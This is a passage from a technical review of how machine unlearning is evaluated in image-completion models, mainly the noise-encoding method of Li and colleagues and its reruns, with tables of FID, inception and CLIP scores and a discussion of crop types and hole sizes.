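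A more direct remedy is to cut out the filled area and score it alone. This removes the dilution, but a patch of 64 × 64 pixels from the middle of a church may show only a piece of wall, which no classifier could identify as a church. Experimenters should therefore also score the same patches from the real pictures. If the classifier recognises few of those, its failure to recognise the generated ones is weak evidence of forgetting.

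### Classifier accuracy on the forgotten class

A classifier gives every label on a fixed list a number z, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of "church" = exp(z for "church") / sum of exp(z) over all labels

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1. None of ImageNet's 1,000 labels stands for noise or "none of these", so even a noise picture gets one of them. The classifier was not trained on such pictures, and the top label may have a low probability or a surprisingly high one.

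Accuracy on the forgotten class is the number of pictures given the forgotten label divided by the number that should have shown that class. If the forgotten class is churches, accuracy stays high when the model still produces churches. It falls towards zero when the model produces barns or noise, since noise is unlikely to receive the one label out of 1,000 that counts. Many papers report the reverse, the share of pictures in which the classifier does not find the concept, as the forgetting success rate.

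A high forgetting success rate can also come from general damage to the images. Xiahou and colleagues tested SAEUron, which suppresses selected internal features while the model runs, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It had the highest average forgetting success rate of the five methods compared, at 97.4%, but its average FID on unrelated content was 266.8 (lower is better). Their own method had a success rate of 95.4% and an FID of 82.3.

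*UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark of stylised pictures, therefore adds two accuracy scores for content the model should keep. One covers other concepts in the same domain, such as other styles when a style is the target, and the other covers a different domain, such as objects. These scores show when a model has become worse at everything, but they don't measure what it now produces in response to the forgotten concept.

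*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* found an example of such a hidden change when it used a separate detector to check for people in pictures made after the removal of nudity. With Receler, one of the ten methods compared, up to 38.58% of the pictures contained no person. A nudity classifier would count these as successes, although the aim was to produce a clothed person.

Classifiers also miss many pictures that show the target. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* tested several common classifiers on labeled pictures, half of which contained the target. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, had no false positives for churches but detected only 74.0% of the churches in ImageNet, 75.8% of those from Stable Diffusion and 56.2% of those in LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. NudeNet, a nudity detector, detected about half of the nude pictures. Q16, a more general classifier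 of harmful pictures, detected 5.8% of the generated ones.

These misses make erasure look more successful than it is. If ResNet-50 detects 75.8% of churches and finds them in 10% of an erased model's pictures, the true share is about 13%. If it detects only 56.2%, the true share is about 18%. This correction holds only if the erased model's churches are as easy to recognise as ordinary ones, and partly erased churches may well be harder to recognise.

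As a replacement, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* offers a classifier built on CLIP's picture encoder, with a separate output for each of four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. It was trained on both real and generated pictures, and it classified 97.8% to 99.2% of generated test pictures correctly, depending on the concept. The original model made all of these test pictures, so the figures do not show how well the classifier handles the distorted or noisy output of an unlearned model.

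### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question, such as "Does this picture show a church?", and answers in words. The simplest score is the share of pictures that get a yes. Another is the average probability of "yes", which Merchant and Levy used for their forgotten dog breeds. Either score should be high for a church and low for a barn or noise, so a single question about the forgotten class, like a classifier, doesn't distinguish a barn from noise.

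The advantage of these models is that an experimenter can ask a second question without training anything new. The answer to "Does the filled area show recognisable objects or only static?" distinguishes a barn from noise. The question has to refer to the filled area because, if a real steeple is visible above the hole, "a church" is a correct answer about the whole picture, whatever the hole contains.

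To build their test set, Ko and colleagues had FLUX.1-dev make three pictures for each candidate prompt, then used the vision-language model Qwen3.5-VL to check whether every requested character or object was visible. They kept a prompt only if all three pictures passed, which left about 28,000 prompts. The check matters because an erasure test means little if the original model did not produce the concept.

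The same precaution would have helped in one of the tests by Xiahou and colleagues. They used the concept classifiers from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* to look for Van Gogh's style in pictures from SDXL-Turbo. When the unmodified model used one denoising step, the classifier missed the style in 57.7% of its pictures, which would therefore have counted as forgotten before any erasure. With four steps, it missed the style in 7.7%.

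### How far automatic verdicts match people

Xiahou and colleagues argue that classifier results can differ from what people see. They show pictures that received similar classifier predictions even though the erased concept is much more visible in some than in others. The examples establish that such disagreements occur, but not how often.

Their parachute results show a conflict between scores that is easier to measure. After ESD, with four denoising steps, the classifier found no parachute in 82.8% of pictures, compared with 2.0% for the unmodified model. By this score, ESD was by far the best method for parachutes. Xiahou and colleagues inspected the pictures and found them dense, abstract and cartoonish. By CLIP accuracy, 67.6% of the pictures still matched the parachute. If both percentages refer to the same pictures, the two scores disagreed on at least 50.4% of them (82.8 + 67.6 −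 100).

Xiahou and colleagues respond by also measuring the model's internal features. These measurements may show whether an erasure changed the features linked to a concept, but they do not show whether a person would recognise a parachute in the finished picture.

None of these results measures how often the scores agree with people. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* compares classifiers with its datasets' labels, and most of its test pictures are clean examples with or without the target. Merchant and Levy's three judges gave similar results, but models trained on similar data could make the same errors.

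Experimenters can measure how often the automatic judge agrees with people by asking people to label a random sample of the outputs. If the two agree on 90% of 200 pictures, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The sample should include clean replacements, noise and damaged pictures, because agreement on clear churches and clear barns alone is weak evidence of agreement on difficult cases.

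### A combination that separates the three outcomes

What counts as success can also depend on the target. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* counts a plain colour or random noise as success when the forgotten thing fills the whole picture, as an ocean might. If the target is an apple on a table, the paper says the table should remain, either empty or with another object on it. A single forgetting score would rate an empty table and a square of noise equally.

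Standard test suites make erasure methods easier to compare. The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, for example, offers nine common metrics for Stable Diffusion because researchers have tested their methods on different data and with different scores. A cropping test also needs at least one score that identifies noise.

FID can serve this purpose if the experimenter cuts out the filled areas and measures their distance to a set of noise patches as well as to the real patches. For VQ-GAN and the MAE, the noise patches should come from the original model's completions of cropped noise images, because Li and colleagues' training method uses those completions as its target and the decoder may not reproduce pure white noise. A low distance to the noise patches is better evidence of noise than a high distance to real churches, which indicates only a difference.

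FID gives one value for a whole set of pictures, so the value is intermediate when half the holes are filled with churches and half with noise. Detecting such a mixture requires checking each picture with a classifier or a vision-language model. The table shows the expected results when each score is computed only on the filled area and the hole is large enough to show the forgotten class.

| Content of the filled area | Forgotten class detected | FID to real patches of that class | FID to noise patches |
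|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten class | Often | Low | High |
| A different, clean picture | Rarely | High | High |
| Noise | Rarely | High | Low |

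## Experiments that remove the centre of the picture

Li and colleagues tested their method mainly on pictures with a square hole in the middle. The method, called noise encoding here, trains the encoder to treat a cropped picture from the forget set as if it were noise. The diffusion model had already been trained on all of Places-365, and VQ-GAN and the MAE on all of ImageNet. For the diffusion model, the forget and retain sets each had 50 classes with 5,000 training pictures per class, or 250,000 per set. For the other two models, each set had 100 classes with only 100 training pictures per class, or 10,000 per set.

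They then scored each model on 5,000 validation pictures per set, 100 per class from Places-365 and 50 per class from ImageNet, none of which the models had trained on. If a model can no longer complete a new picture of a church, the change affects churches in general and not only the photographs in the forget set. The experiment therefore tests whether a class can be removed. It gives little evidence about removing a few photographs at a person's request, because the model would then have to keep the rest of the class. According to Varshney and Torra, earlier work on completion models had removed only classes or whole datasets, not individual pictures.

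### Results for two hole sizes

The table gives each score before and after noise encoding. Successful unlearning should raise the FID and lower the inception score (IS) and CLIP similarity on the forget set, while leaving all three scores unchanged on the retain set.

| Model and hole (patches) | Forget FID | Forget IS | Forget CLIP | Retain FID | Retain IS | Retain CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
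| Diffusion, 8 × 8 | 14.6 → 107.9 | 23.1 → 10.3 | 0.89 → 0.69 | 12.2 → 13.4 | 19.3 → 19.4 | 0.88 → 0.87 |
| Diffusion, 4 × 4 | 6.0 → 39.8 | 11.2 → 10.7 | 0.96 → 0.88 | 7.8 → 8.2 | 10.3 → 10.3 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| VQ-GAN, 8 × 8 | 14.4 → 83.4 | 20.6 → 11.6 | 0.77 → 0.60 | 14.4 → 15.0 | 19.4 → 18.3 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| VQ-GAN, 4 × 4 | 7.8 → 22.0 | 14.2 → 14.1 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 8.4 → 8.6 | 15.1 → 15.0 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
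| MAE, 8 × 8 | 84.1 → 153.0 | 17.4 → 11.0 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 56.7 → 59.9 | 23.0 → 21.8 | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| MAE, 4 × 4 | 15.8 → 45.1 | 46.6 → 34.8 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 11.4 → 12.2 | 50.8 → 49.7 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

The diffusion model separates the forget and retain sets most clearly. With the large hole, its forget-set FID rose more than sevenfold, while its retain-set FID rose by a tenth. In its sample pictures, Li and colleagues describe random noise in the holes of forget pictures, at both hole sizes, and very high-quality completions of retain pictures. They describe VQ-GAN's samples the same way.

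With the small hole, some scores barely changed. VQ-GAN's inception score on the forget set went from 14.2 to 14.1, although its sample pictures had noise in the hole. The classifier used to compute the score could probably still recognise the scene from the surroundings.

The effect is weakest for the MAE. With the large hole, CLIP similarity fell by only 0.04 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set. The MAE, which was trained on randomly hidden patches, completed these pictures poorly even before unlearning, so it had less ability to lose. Its original forget-set FID with the large hole was 84.1, compared with 14.4 for VQ-GAN. The forget classes were also harder for the original MAE than the retain classes, on which its FID was 56.7.

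One pair of samples shows that the method can separate similar classes. VQ-GAN was given pictures of two kinds of fish, one from the forget set and one from the retain set, each with a small hole. The unlearned model filled the hole in the forget-set picture with noise and completed the retain-set picture. The encoder must therefore distinguish the two kinds of fish from the visible region alone, which means the unlearned model still holds enough information about the forgotten class to tell it from a similar one.

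### Four other training targets

No one had published an unlearning method for completion models, so Li and colleagues adapted four methods from other tasks for comparison. All four also train on retain pictures to limit the damage.

- Max Loss is gradient ascent on the forget pictures.
- Noisy Label keeps the ordinary objective but presents Gaussian noise as the correct answer for a forget picture.
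- Retain Label presents a picture from the retain set as the correct answer.
- Random Encoder changes only the encoder, as noise encoding does. Its target is a list of random numbers, whereas noise encoding uses the original encoder's response to a noise picture.

The next table shows the FID with the large hole.

| Method | Diffusion, forget | Diffusion, retain | VQ-GAN, forget | VQ-GAN, retain | MAE, forget | MAE, retain |
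|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| Max Loss | 45.7 | 34.1 | 115.2 | 16.9 | 112.6 | 75.8 |
| Noisy Label | 36.9 | 14.7 | 79.5 | 14.8 | 136.5 | 60.4 |
| Retain Label | 104.7 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 145.3 | 72.8 |
| Random Encoder | 30.6 | 15.3 | 72.8 | 14.7 | 146.4 | 58.1 |
| Noise encoding | 107.9 | 13.4 | 83.4 | 15.0 | 153.0 | 59.9 |

Max Loss damaged the diffusion model almost as much on the retain set as on the forget set. On VQ-GAN, however, it caused more forgetting than noise encoding by all three scores. Its forget-set inception score was 11.0, compared with 11.6 for noise encoding, and its CLIP similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.60. Its retain-set FID was worse, at 16.9 compared with 15.0, but a developer who cares most about complete forgetting might accept that.

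Retain Label had the opposite result on VQ-GAN, where it raised the forget-set FID only to 23.3. The training objective may explain both outcomes. For VQ-GAN, all the methods except Random Encoder and noise encoding rely on the discriminator, the network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones. Max Loss quickly spoils the completions by pushing the model to make them look fake. Retain Label pushes the model towards completions that look real, so it has little effect on the forgotten classes, whose completions already looked real.

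Noisy Label and Random Encoder performed nearly as well as noise encoding on VQ-GAN and the MAE, but they failed on the diffusion model, especially with the small hole. In that setting, Random Encoder raised the FID from 6.0 to 11.6 on the forget set and from 7.8 to 15.3 on the retain set, so it did more harm to the pictures it should protect than to the ones it should remove. Noisy Label left the two sets with similar FIDs, 18.5 and 19.6.

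Noise encoding is thus the only one of the five methods that worked reasonably well on all three models, but its lead is large only on the diffusion model. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because Li and colleagues ran every method with the same settings, including the forgetting weight α they had chosen for their own method. Their tables give one value per case and don't show how much results vary over repeated runs or other random draws of classes, so a gap such as 79.5 against 83.4 may be due to chance.

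### When other pictures score like noise

Retain Label came close to noise encoding on the diffusion model, although it does not train the model to produce noise. The denoiser is given the visible part of a forget picture together with a noisy retain picture, and learns to estimate the noise in the retain picture. If this training worked as intended, the model would fill the missing middle of a church picture with the middle of an unrelated scene, such as a kitchen.

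Even so, the scores on the forget set were nearly the same. Feng and colleagues later ran both methods on VQ-GAN, calling noise encoding "Composite Loss", and the scores were even closer.

| Experiment | Method | Forget FID | Forget IS | Forget CLIP | Retain FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, diffusion | Noise encoding | 107.9 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 13.4 |
| Li and colleagues, diffusion | Retain Label | 104.7 | 12.3 | 0.69 | 23.1 |
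| Feng and colleagues, VQ-GAN | Composite Loss | 103.2 | 14.3 | 0.48 | 37.9 |
| Feng and colleagues, VQ-GAN | Retain Label | 106.0 | 14.4 | 0.47 | 46.3 |

The diffusion model showed the same pattern with the small hole. Forget-set FID was 39.8 for noise encoding and 35.1 for Retain Label, and CLIP similarity was 0.88 and 0.89, respectively. Retain Label differs more visibly from noise encoding in the damage it does to the retain set, but that damage is unrelated to what fills the holes in forget pictures.

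The evidence for noise therefore comes from the sample pictures. In describing the diffusion samples, Li and colleagues report that their own method produces noise, that the other methods damage the retain set, and that Random Encoder in particular fails to forget. They do not describe what Retain Label generated in the missing centre. Its training target makes scenery more likely than noise, but the scores would also fit a blurred mixture of the two.

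The samples cover only a few of the 5,000 forget pictures, and Li and colleagues do not report how many holes were filled with noise. They plotted the CLIP embeddings of 50 completions per set with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane. The retain-set completions lay close to the real pictures. Most of the forget-set completions lay far away, though some may not have, and a point far from the real picture could represent noise or an unrelated scene.

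The MAE results for Retain Label also need care, because the paper gives two different targets for the method. The target is noise in the printed formula, as in Noisy Label, but a retain picture in the sentence below it. The formula is probably a misprint, since the two methods produced different scores, with retain-set FIDs of 72.8 and 60.4.

### Substitute retain pictures and the forgetting weight

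A company may no longer have the pictures its model should still handle well, for instance because its data policy required deleting them. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the unlearning with the retain set replaced by an equal number of pictures from classes in neither the retain set nor the forget set, drawn from the other 800 classes of ImageNet or the other 265 of Places-365. They then scored the model on the original retain classes.

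| Model, 8 × 8 hole | Forget FID, real retain set | Forget FID, substitutes | Retain FID, real retain set | Retain FID, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 107.9 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| VQ-GAN | 83.4 | 69.7 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| MAE | 153.0 | 133.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 |

They call the loss from using substitutes slight, which is fair for the MAE on the retain set but understates the loss for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's forget-set FID rose by 93.3 with the real retain set and by 60.9 with substitutes, about a third less. With the small hole, its forget-set FID was 39.8 with the real retain set and 29.0 with substitutes.

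The substitute runs also give some evidence about the many classes in neither the forget set nor the retain set, which the main scores leave out. The scored retain classes weren't used in this unlearning, so they can represent those other classes. The diffusion model's FID on them rose from 12.2 to 17.9 with the large hole, VQ-GAN's from 14.4 to 17.6 and the MAE's from 56.7 to 61.1. Noise encoding thus does some harm to classes that weren't protected during training, but is far from erasing them.

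A further test on ImageNet kept the real retain classes but cut the pictures from 100 per class to as few as one. The program repeated the remaining pictures to keep the two sets balanced, so when a class had only one picture, that picture appeared 100 times as often. The results got only a little worse, so one picture per class is apparently enough to keep the encoder near its old behaviour. This is probably because the training starts from a model that already completes these classes well and only has to preserve that behaviour.

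The MAE responded to the forgetting weight α much as VQ-GAN did. Its forget-set FID was 179.0 at α = 0.01, 205.1 at 0.1 and 213.0 at both 0.25 and 1, while the retain-set FID stayed between 113.2 and 116.7. Li and colleagues chose α = 0.25 based on the results for these two models and also used it for the diffusion model.

The CLIP scores from the same test don't match those from the main experiment. At α = 0.25, VQ-GAN's retain-set similarity was 0.65 in this test but 0.74 in the main experiment, with the same hole and weight. The MAE's was 0.80 in this test and 0.72 in the main experiment. The α test used fewer pictures, but that should hardly change an average similarity, so something else must have differed between the two evaluations. The fall of 0.04 in the MAE's CLIP similarity is smaller than this unexplained gap.

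### Reruns by other groups

Two later groups reran noise encoding on completion models. Feng and colleagues compared it with their own method on the same three types of model, using the same number of randomly drawn classes. They removed the central 50% of each picture, compared with 25% or 33% for the large hole above. Xuan and Li (2025) tested the MAE on masked ImageNet pictures in *RUB*, a benchmark for how well unlearned models withstand attempts to recover what they lost. They took their forget and retain classes from Li and colleagues' published list.

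| Rerun | Model | Forget FID | Retain FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Diffusion | 82.1 → 149.2 | 81.5 → 98.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | VQ-GAN | 21.8 → 103.2 | 18.2 → 37.9 |
| Feng and colleagues | MAE | 16.3 → 149.8 | 14.9 → 74.1 |
| Xuan and Li | MAE | 103.4 → 306.4 | 96.1 → 100.2 |

The unmodified MAE had a forget-set FID of 84.1 in the original paper and 16.3 and 103.4 in the reruns. These starting values differ so much that only the changes within each experiment are informative.

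Forgetting replicated in every case, but there is weaker support for the claim that retained classes are almost unharmed. The MAE's retain-set FID rose by 4.1 in the test by Xuan and Li, close to the original increase of 3.2, but by 59.3 in the test by Feng and colleagues. In the latter test, VQ-GAN's rose by 19.7, compared with 0.6 originally. The larger hole may account for part of this. The implementation may too, because Feng and colleagues describe Composite Loss as Noisy Label with an added loss on the retain set, which is not quite the encoder-only method. They were also promoting a competing method, although nothing suggests that they weakened the comparison on purpose. Varshney and Torra, who propose another competing method, also report that the earlier method may complete retain pictures inconsistently.

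The simpler comparison methods did not replicate well. On VQ-GAN, Max Loss raised the forget-set FID from 14.4 to 115.2 in the original experiment, but only from 21.8 to 23.5 in the rerun. Retain Label hardly affected VQ-GAN in the original but raised the FID from 21.8 to 106.0 in the rerun. On the diffusion model, Retain Label had a strong effect in the original but almost none in the rerun (82.1 to 86.1). The ranking of these methods evidently depends on details of each group's training code, so neither ranking is very reliable.

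Feng and colleagues' method had better FID scores than Composite Loss on both the forget and retain sets for all three models. On VQ-GAN, its strictest setting gave a forget-set FID of 139.2 and a retain-set FID of 26.4. Loosening the limit ε on the distance from noise lowered these to 109.3 and 20.3. On the diffusion model, the loosest setting gave a retain-set FID of 53.0, well below the original model's 81.5. This gap is hard to explain, because the training target for retain pictures is the original model's own output, and is a reason to read the diffusion results with caution.

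Xuan and Li also tested SalUn, an unlearning method that uses a map of the most relevant weights to change some faster than others. It raised the MAE's forget-set FID to 330.8, slightly higher than noise encoding did, but also raised the retain-set FID from 96.1 to 130.5. In their recovery tests, specially altered input pictures could make models unlearned with either method produce forgotten content again.

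None of these experiments compared a large completion model with one retrained from scratch without the forget classes. Xuan and Li omitted this comparison because retraining on so much data is usually impractical. Without it, their forget-set FID of 107.9 is hard to interpret, since a retrained model could fill the holes plausibly and score far lower. Varshney and Torra included a retrained model, but only for a simple autoencoder on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel images.

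The completion models are also old. Palette dates from 2021, the MAE from 2022 and the VQ-GAN version from 2023, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the centre-crop experiment on a newer model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only standard research datasets and did not try a practical case such as removing pornography.

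## Experiments that move, resize or scatter the missing region

Li and colleagues tested whether forgetting depends on where the missing region is. They removed a region along one side of each picture and had VQ-GAN extend the picture up, down, left or right. They also tried outpainting, with only the middle of the picture visible.

They conclude that noise encoding is "robust to different cropping types" and support this with sample pictures for each of the five tasks. They also call the method robust to changes in the share of the picture removed, based on plots of FID and CLIP similarity for several completion tasks, but give no values for these curves in the text or a table. The scores come from 500 pictures per set, which makes the FIDs too high to compare with those of the main experiment.

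The only printed values for different hole sizes are those for the two central holes, which show forgetting at both sizes.

### Scattered patches

Li and colleagues also tested the MAE with random masks, because it had learned from randomly masked pictures. They plotted the scores of the original and unlearned models against the share of patches removed, and showed example pictures with 25% and 50% removed. They describe the two models as almost identical on the retain set. On the forget set, they report a significant drop in quality but do not say that the gaps contain noise.

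The exact shares of removed patches are slightly uncertain. The caption gives 128 of 256 patches as an example of 50%, but the MAE's 224 × 224-pixel pictures contain only 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If the program removed 128 of those, the share was 65%.

Scattered gaps are easier to fill than a single hole of the same total area. In a central hole of 8 × 8 patches, 36 of the 64 missing patches have no visible neighbour above, below or to either side. If half of all patches are missing at random, only about 6% of the missing ones (0.5⁴) lack such a neighbour, ignoring those at the picture's edge. If a quarter are missing, about 0.4% do. A model can therefore fill most scattered gaps by continuing nearby colours and lines, without identifying what the picture shows.

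Random masks are a poor test of whether a model retains information about what churches look like, but a better test of whether its response to churches depends on one particular layout. The reported drop in quality suggests that, for the MAE, forgetting is not limited to a square hole in the middle of the image.

### Crops used in training and crops used in testing

The unlearning program also crops the pictures it trains on. If the model fills a missing left half with noise after training only on pictures with central holes, that would show that forgetting extends to new layouts. The same result would show only that the training worked if the program had also used pictures with missing left halves. This difference matters because a developer can't control which part of a picture a user will hide.

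Li and colleagues do not state which crops they used during unlearning. Their formula contains a general cropping operation, with central crops and random masks as examples, but they do not list it among their training settings. They wrote that they obtained "multiple models" when they varied the forgetting weight α, but for the crop tests they mention only generating pictures under different patterns. This weakly suggests that they used a single unlearned VQ-GAN for those tests, although its training could have included many kinds of crop.

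The code could settle the question, but the repository was still private pending a compliance review, according to an undated comment, apparently by Li and colleagues, on the paper's Hugging Face page.

Feng and colleagues ran similar crop tests with their own method and leave the same gap. Their phrase "inpainting and expansion task unlearning" suggests instead that each task had its own training run. The two papers show that unlearning can produce noise in holes at many positions, but not that a model trained on one position will also produce noise at the others.

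An experimenter could test this by unlearning with central holes only, then moving the hole without retraining the model. Repeating the test with each crop type in training would show which types produce forgetting that carries over to other crops. Training on random masks might carry over best, because the encoder could not rely on a fixed layout.

### Choosing how much to forget

The method that Feng and colleagues propose lets a developer choose how complete the forgetting should be. It uses two distances:

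- f₁ is the distance between the new model's completions of forget pictures and the original model's completions of cropped noise.
- f₂ is the distance between the two models' completions of the same retain pictures.

Training minimises f₂ while keeping f₁ at or below the limit ε, so a smaller ε means fuller forgetting. The paper's statement that performance on the forget set "gradually improves" as ε increases means that the model produces better pictures of forgotten content, and so has forgotten less. Labels such as "ε-25%" refer to a limit one quarter of the way from the strictest value to the loosest, not to a subtraction from ε.

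The method aims for models that are Pareto optimal, which means that no other available model is at least as good on both distances and better on one. Suppose that a developer could choose from five models with these invented values:

| Model | f₁, distance from the noise target | f₂, change on retain pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 2 |

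Model C is not Pareto optimal, because B has lower values on both distances. The other four are, since switching between any two of them improves one distance and worsens the other. With ε = 5, models A, B and C meet the limit, and B is best because it changes the retain pictures least. With ε = 7, D is best.

Training has two phases. The first finds the ends of the range. At the strict end, f₁ is as low as possible, and f₂ is as low as it can be given that f₁. At the loose end, the priorities are reversed. In the second phase, the developer picks a value of ε between these ends and trains a model for it. Every training step moves the weights against this direction:

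direction = gradient of f₂ + η × gradient of f₁

The number η is zero if improving the retain pictures already reduces f₁ fast enough. Otherwise, the program sets η just large enough to achieve the required reduction. Once f₁ is below ε, the rule allows f₁ to rise again, which gives the program more freedom to repair the retain pictures.

### Results across the range

The next table gives the FIDs for the central hole.

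| Setting | MAE, forget | MAE, retain | VQ-GAN, forget | VQ-GAN, retain | Diffusion, forget | Diffusion, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| Strictest ε | 154.6 | 68.5 | 139.2 | 26.4 | 165.1 | 95.4 |
| 25% of the range | 85.4 | 59.1 | 130.7 | 24.6 | 138.0 | 84.2 |
| 50% of the range | 57.8 | 51.0 | 123.3 | 22.7 | 118.8 | 71.4 |
| 75% of the range | 42.5 | 31.8 | 116.6 | 20.6 | 104.2 | 63.6 |
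| Loosest ε | 31.3 | 25.8 | 109.3 | 20.3 | 90.0 | 53.0 |

Loosening ε lowers both FIDs in all three models, as intended, but the effect differs greatly between models. VQ-GAN still forgets strongly at the loosest setting. The MAE's forget-set FID falls by almost half in the first quarter of the range, and at the loosest setting its forget and retain sets score nearly the same. Its CLIP similarity there is 0.82 on the forget set and 0.84 on the retain set, down from 0.88 on both before unlearning. This is closer to mild damage across all pictures than to selective forgetting, so some settings in the range may not remove the forgotten classes.

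The guarantee of Pareto optimality is also weaker in practice, because the proof assumes that f₁ and f₂ are convex (roughly bowl-shaped) near the solution, and neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that without it they can guarantee only weaker properties.

In practice, the MAE's training did not reach the loose end of the range in the proof. The original model has f₂ = 0 by definition, apart from random variation between runs, so a model at the loose end should complete retain pictures just as the original does. Instead, the MAE's retain-set FID rose from 14.9 to 25.8.

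Even a true optimum for f₁ and f₂ may not be optimal for FID. On the MAE, the simpler Noisy Label method had a forget-set FID of 135.5 and a retain-set FID of 63.9, and none of the five settings in the table beats it on both. But it compares less well with them on inception score.

A company that has deleted its retain pictures could still use the method. When Feng and colleagues replaced the whole retain set with pictures from other classes, retain-set FID in the strictest setting barely changed for the MAE and the diffusion model, and rose from 26.4 to 29.8 for VQ-GAN. VQ-GAN's forget-set FID rose from 139.2 to 147.2, which suggests more forgetting, but its CLIP similarity to the real pictures also rose, from 0.46 to 0.62, which suggests less.

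### Half pictures, strips and smaller holes

Feng and colleagues varied the crop because they found it hard to test their models with published attacks, which mostly target single concepts in text-to-image models. They used VQ-GAN for the following tests:

| Task | Visible region | Share of the picture missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outpainting | Central 25% | 75% |
| Upward extension | Lower half | 50% |
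| Leftward extension | Right half | 50% |
| Downward extension | Upper 75% | 25% |
| Rightward extension | Left 75% | 25% |
| Inpainting | Everything except the central sixteenth | 6.25% |

The text and captions conflict on two of these tasks. For leftward extension, one passage says the left half of the picture is visible, but the captions and a later passage say it is the right half, which fits the task's name. For inpainting, the text says the central sixteenth is kept, while the caption says it is removed. The caption must be right, because inpainting fills a hole inside a picture.

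Feng and colleagues report that in all six tasks, their method's completions of forget pictures were closer to Gaussian noise than those of the other methods compared, and that it harmed retain pictures less. They support these claims only with sample pictures. They also give only sample pictures for their MAE test, in which random masks hid 50% of each picture.

The caption for the smallest hole describes it both as 25% and as one sixteenth of the picture, which is consistent only if 25% refers to the length of each side (0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16). By the same rule, the "50%" hole in the main experiment would cover a quarter of the picture, the same as Li and colleagues' larger hole in VQ-GAN and the diffusion model. In that case, a difference in hole size could not explain why the rerun of noise encoding did more harm to retain pictures. Another caption labels the smallest hole 50%, so the true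 sizes remain uncertain.

For outpainting, upward extension and leftward extension, Feng and colleagues also increased ε in finer steps of 16% of the range. The completions of forget pictures improved gradually, and the damage to retain pictures shrank. With smaller missing regions, the pictures changed less as ε increased. One likely reason is that less of the picture can change. A developer who chose ε by looking only at small missing regions might overlook a loss of forgetting that would be obvious when half the picture is missing.

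In both papers, all the sample pictures with a missing side or outer area come from VQ-GAN. The published samples and tables for diffusion-based completion models cover only central holes. The claim that forgetting holds wherever the hole is therefore remains untested for diffusion models, the type most current image generators use.

### Why very small and very large holes are weak tests

When the hole is small, a correct filling is poor evidence that a model remembers churches. Varshney and Torra expect a retrained model to keep general patterns, and those patterns would be enough to continue a wall.

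Noise in a small hole is more informative because even a model never trained on churches could have filled the hole properly, so the noise shows that the unlearned model treats churches differently. But a small hole is also the easiest case for noise encoding, because nearly the whole church is visible and the encoder can recognise it.

When the missing region is very large, the visible part may not be enough to identify the class. If only a strip of sky is visible, the picture could show a church from the forget set or a barn from the retain set. No model can reliably fill one with noise and the other with a building when the two inputs look the same. The original model would also rarely reconstruct the church from the sky alone, so a failure to do so after unlearning is weak evidence of forgetting.

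The loss function for VQ-GAN and the MAE suggests what noise encoding will do in such cases. Let p be the probability that an ambiguous input comes from the forget set, given that training uses equal numbers of pictures from both sets. If all noise encodings are treated as a single point, the average loss for this input is:

(1 − p) × distance to the normal encoding + α × p × distance to the noise encoding

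A weighted sum of two straight-line distances is smallest at the point with the larger weight. At α = 0.25, the noise encoding has the larger weight only if 0.25p > 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.8. The encoder should therefore complete an ambiguous picture normally unless it is more than 80% likely to belong to the forget set. (If the program squares the distances, the best encoding is a mixture of the two.)

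This calculation predicts that, as the hole grows, noise encoding will start to miss pictures in the forget set before it does much harm to those in the retain set. A plot of scores against hole size could test this if it showed the original and unlearned models separately for each set and included very large holes.

The most useful hole sizes lie between these extremes. An experimenter can find them by completing the same pictures with the original model and with a model trained without any pictures of churches. A hole is suitable if the original model fills it with recognisable parts of a church and the other model does not.

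### Changes to the visible region

The crop tests by Li and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues hide part of the picture but keep the visible pixels' original values, size and position. Neither group reports tests with rotation, mirroring, rescaling, blur, compression or changes of colour.

Unlike these experiments, ordinary cropping usually keeps one part of a photograph and enlarges it, so a steeple that was 50 pixels tall might become 150. The model then receives a familiar object at an unfamiliar scale. Sharing a picture online can also compress it, and a screenshot can change its size and sharpness.

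Such changes matter because noise encoding works only if the encoder recognises a picture as part of the forget set. A change that hides the class from the unlearned encoder but leaves enough detail to complete the picture could bring the forgotten content back. Xuan and Li's recovery tests make this more credible, since their specially altered inputs had that effect on the MAE. But they deliberately searched for harmful alterations, and an ordinary blur or rotation may be much less effective.

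To measure the effect, an experimenter could alter the visible region and give the same altered picture to both the original and the unlearned model. If the original model can no longer complete the church, the test is uninformative. If both models complete it, forgetting has failed under that change. The experimenter should also vary the strength of each change, because a slight blur may leave the class obvious while a strong one removes the details needed to complete the picture.

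## Checking whether the noise still carries the forgotten picture

The noise that an unlearned model generates in the missing middle of a test picture can still contain information about the forgotten class. The model never receives that missing part, so its output depends only on the visible region, its weights and random numbers. If the noise contains traces of a church's visible walls and steeple, the user learns nothing new, because the user supplied them. Forgetting has failed if the noise contains information the weights still hold about churches in general or about one church in the training data.

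### Inspection by eye

Unlearning papers usually show the cropped input, the original model's completion and the unlearned model's completion side by side. A recognisable steeple or a patch of the right stonework in the unlearned model's completion would be evidence against forgetting.

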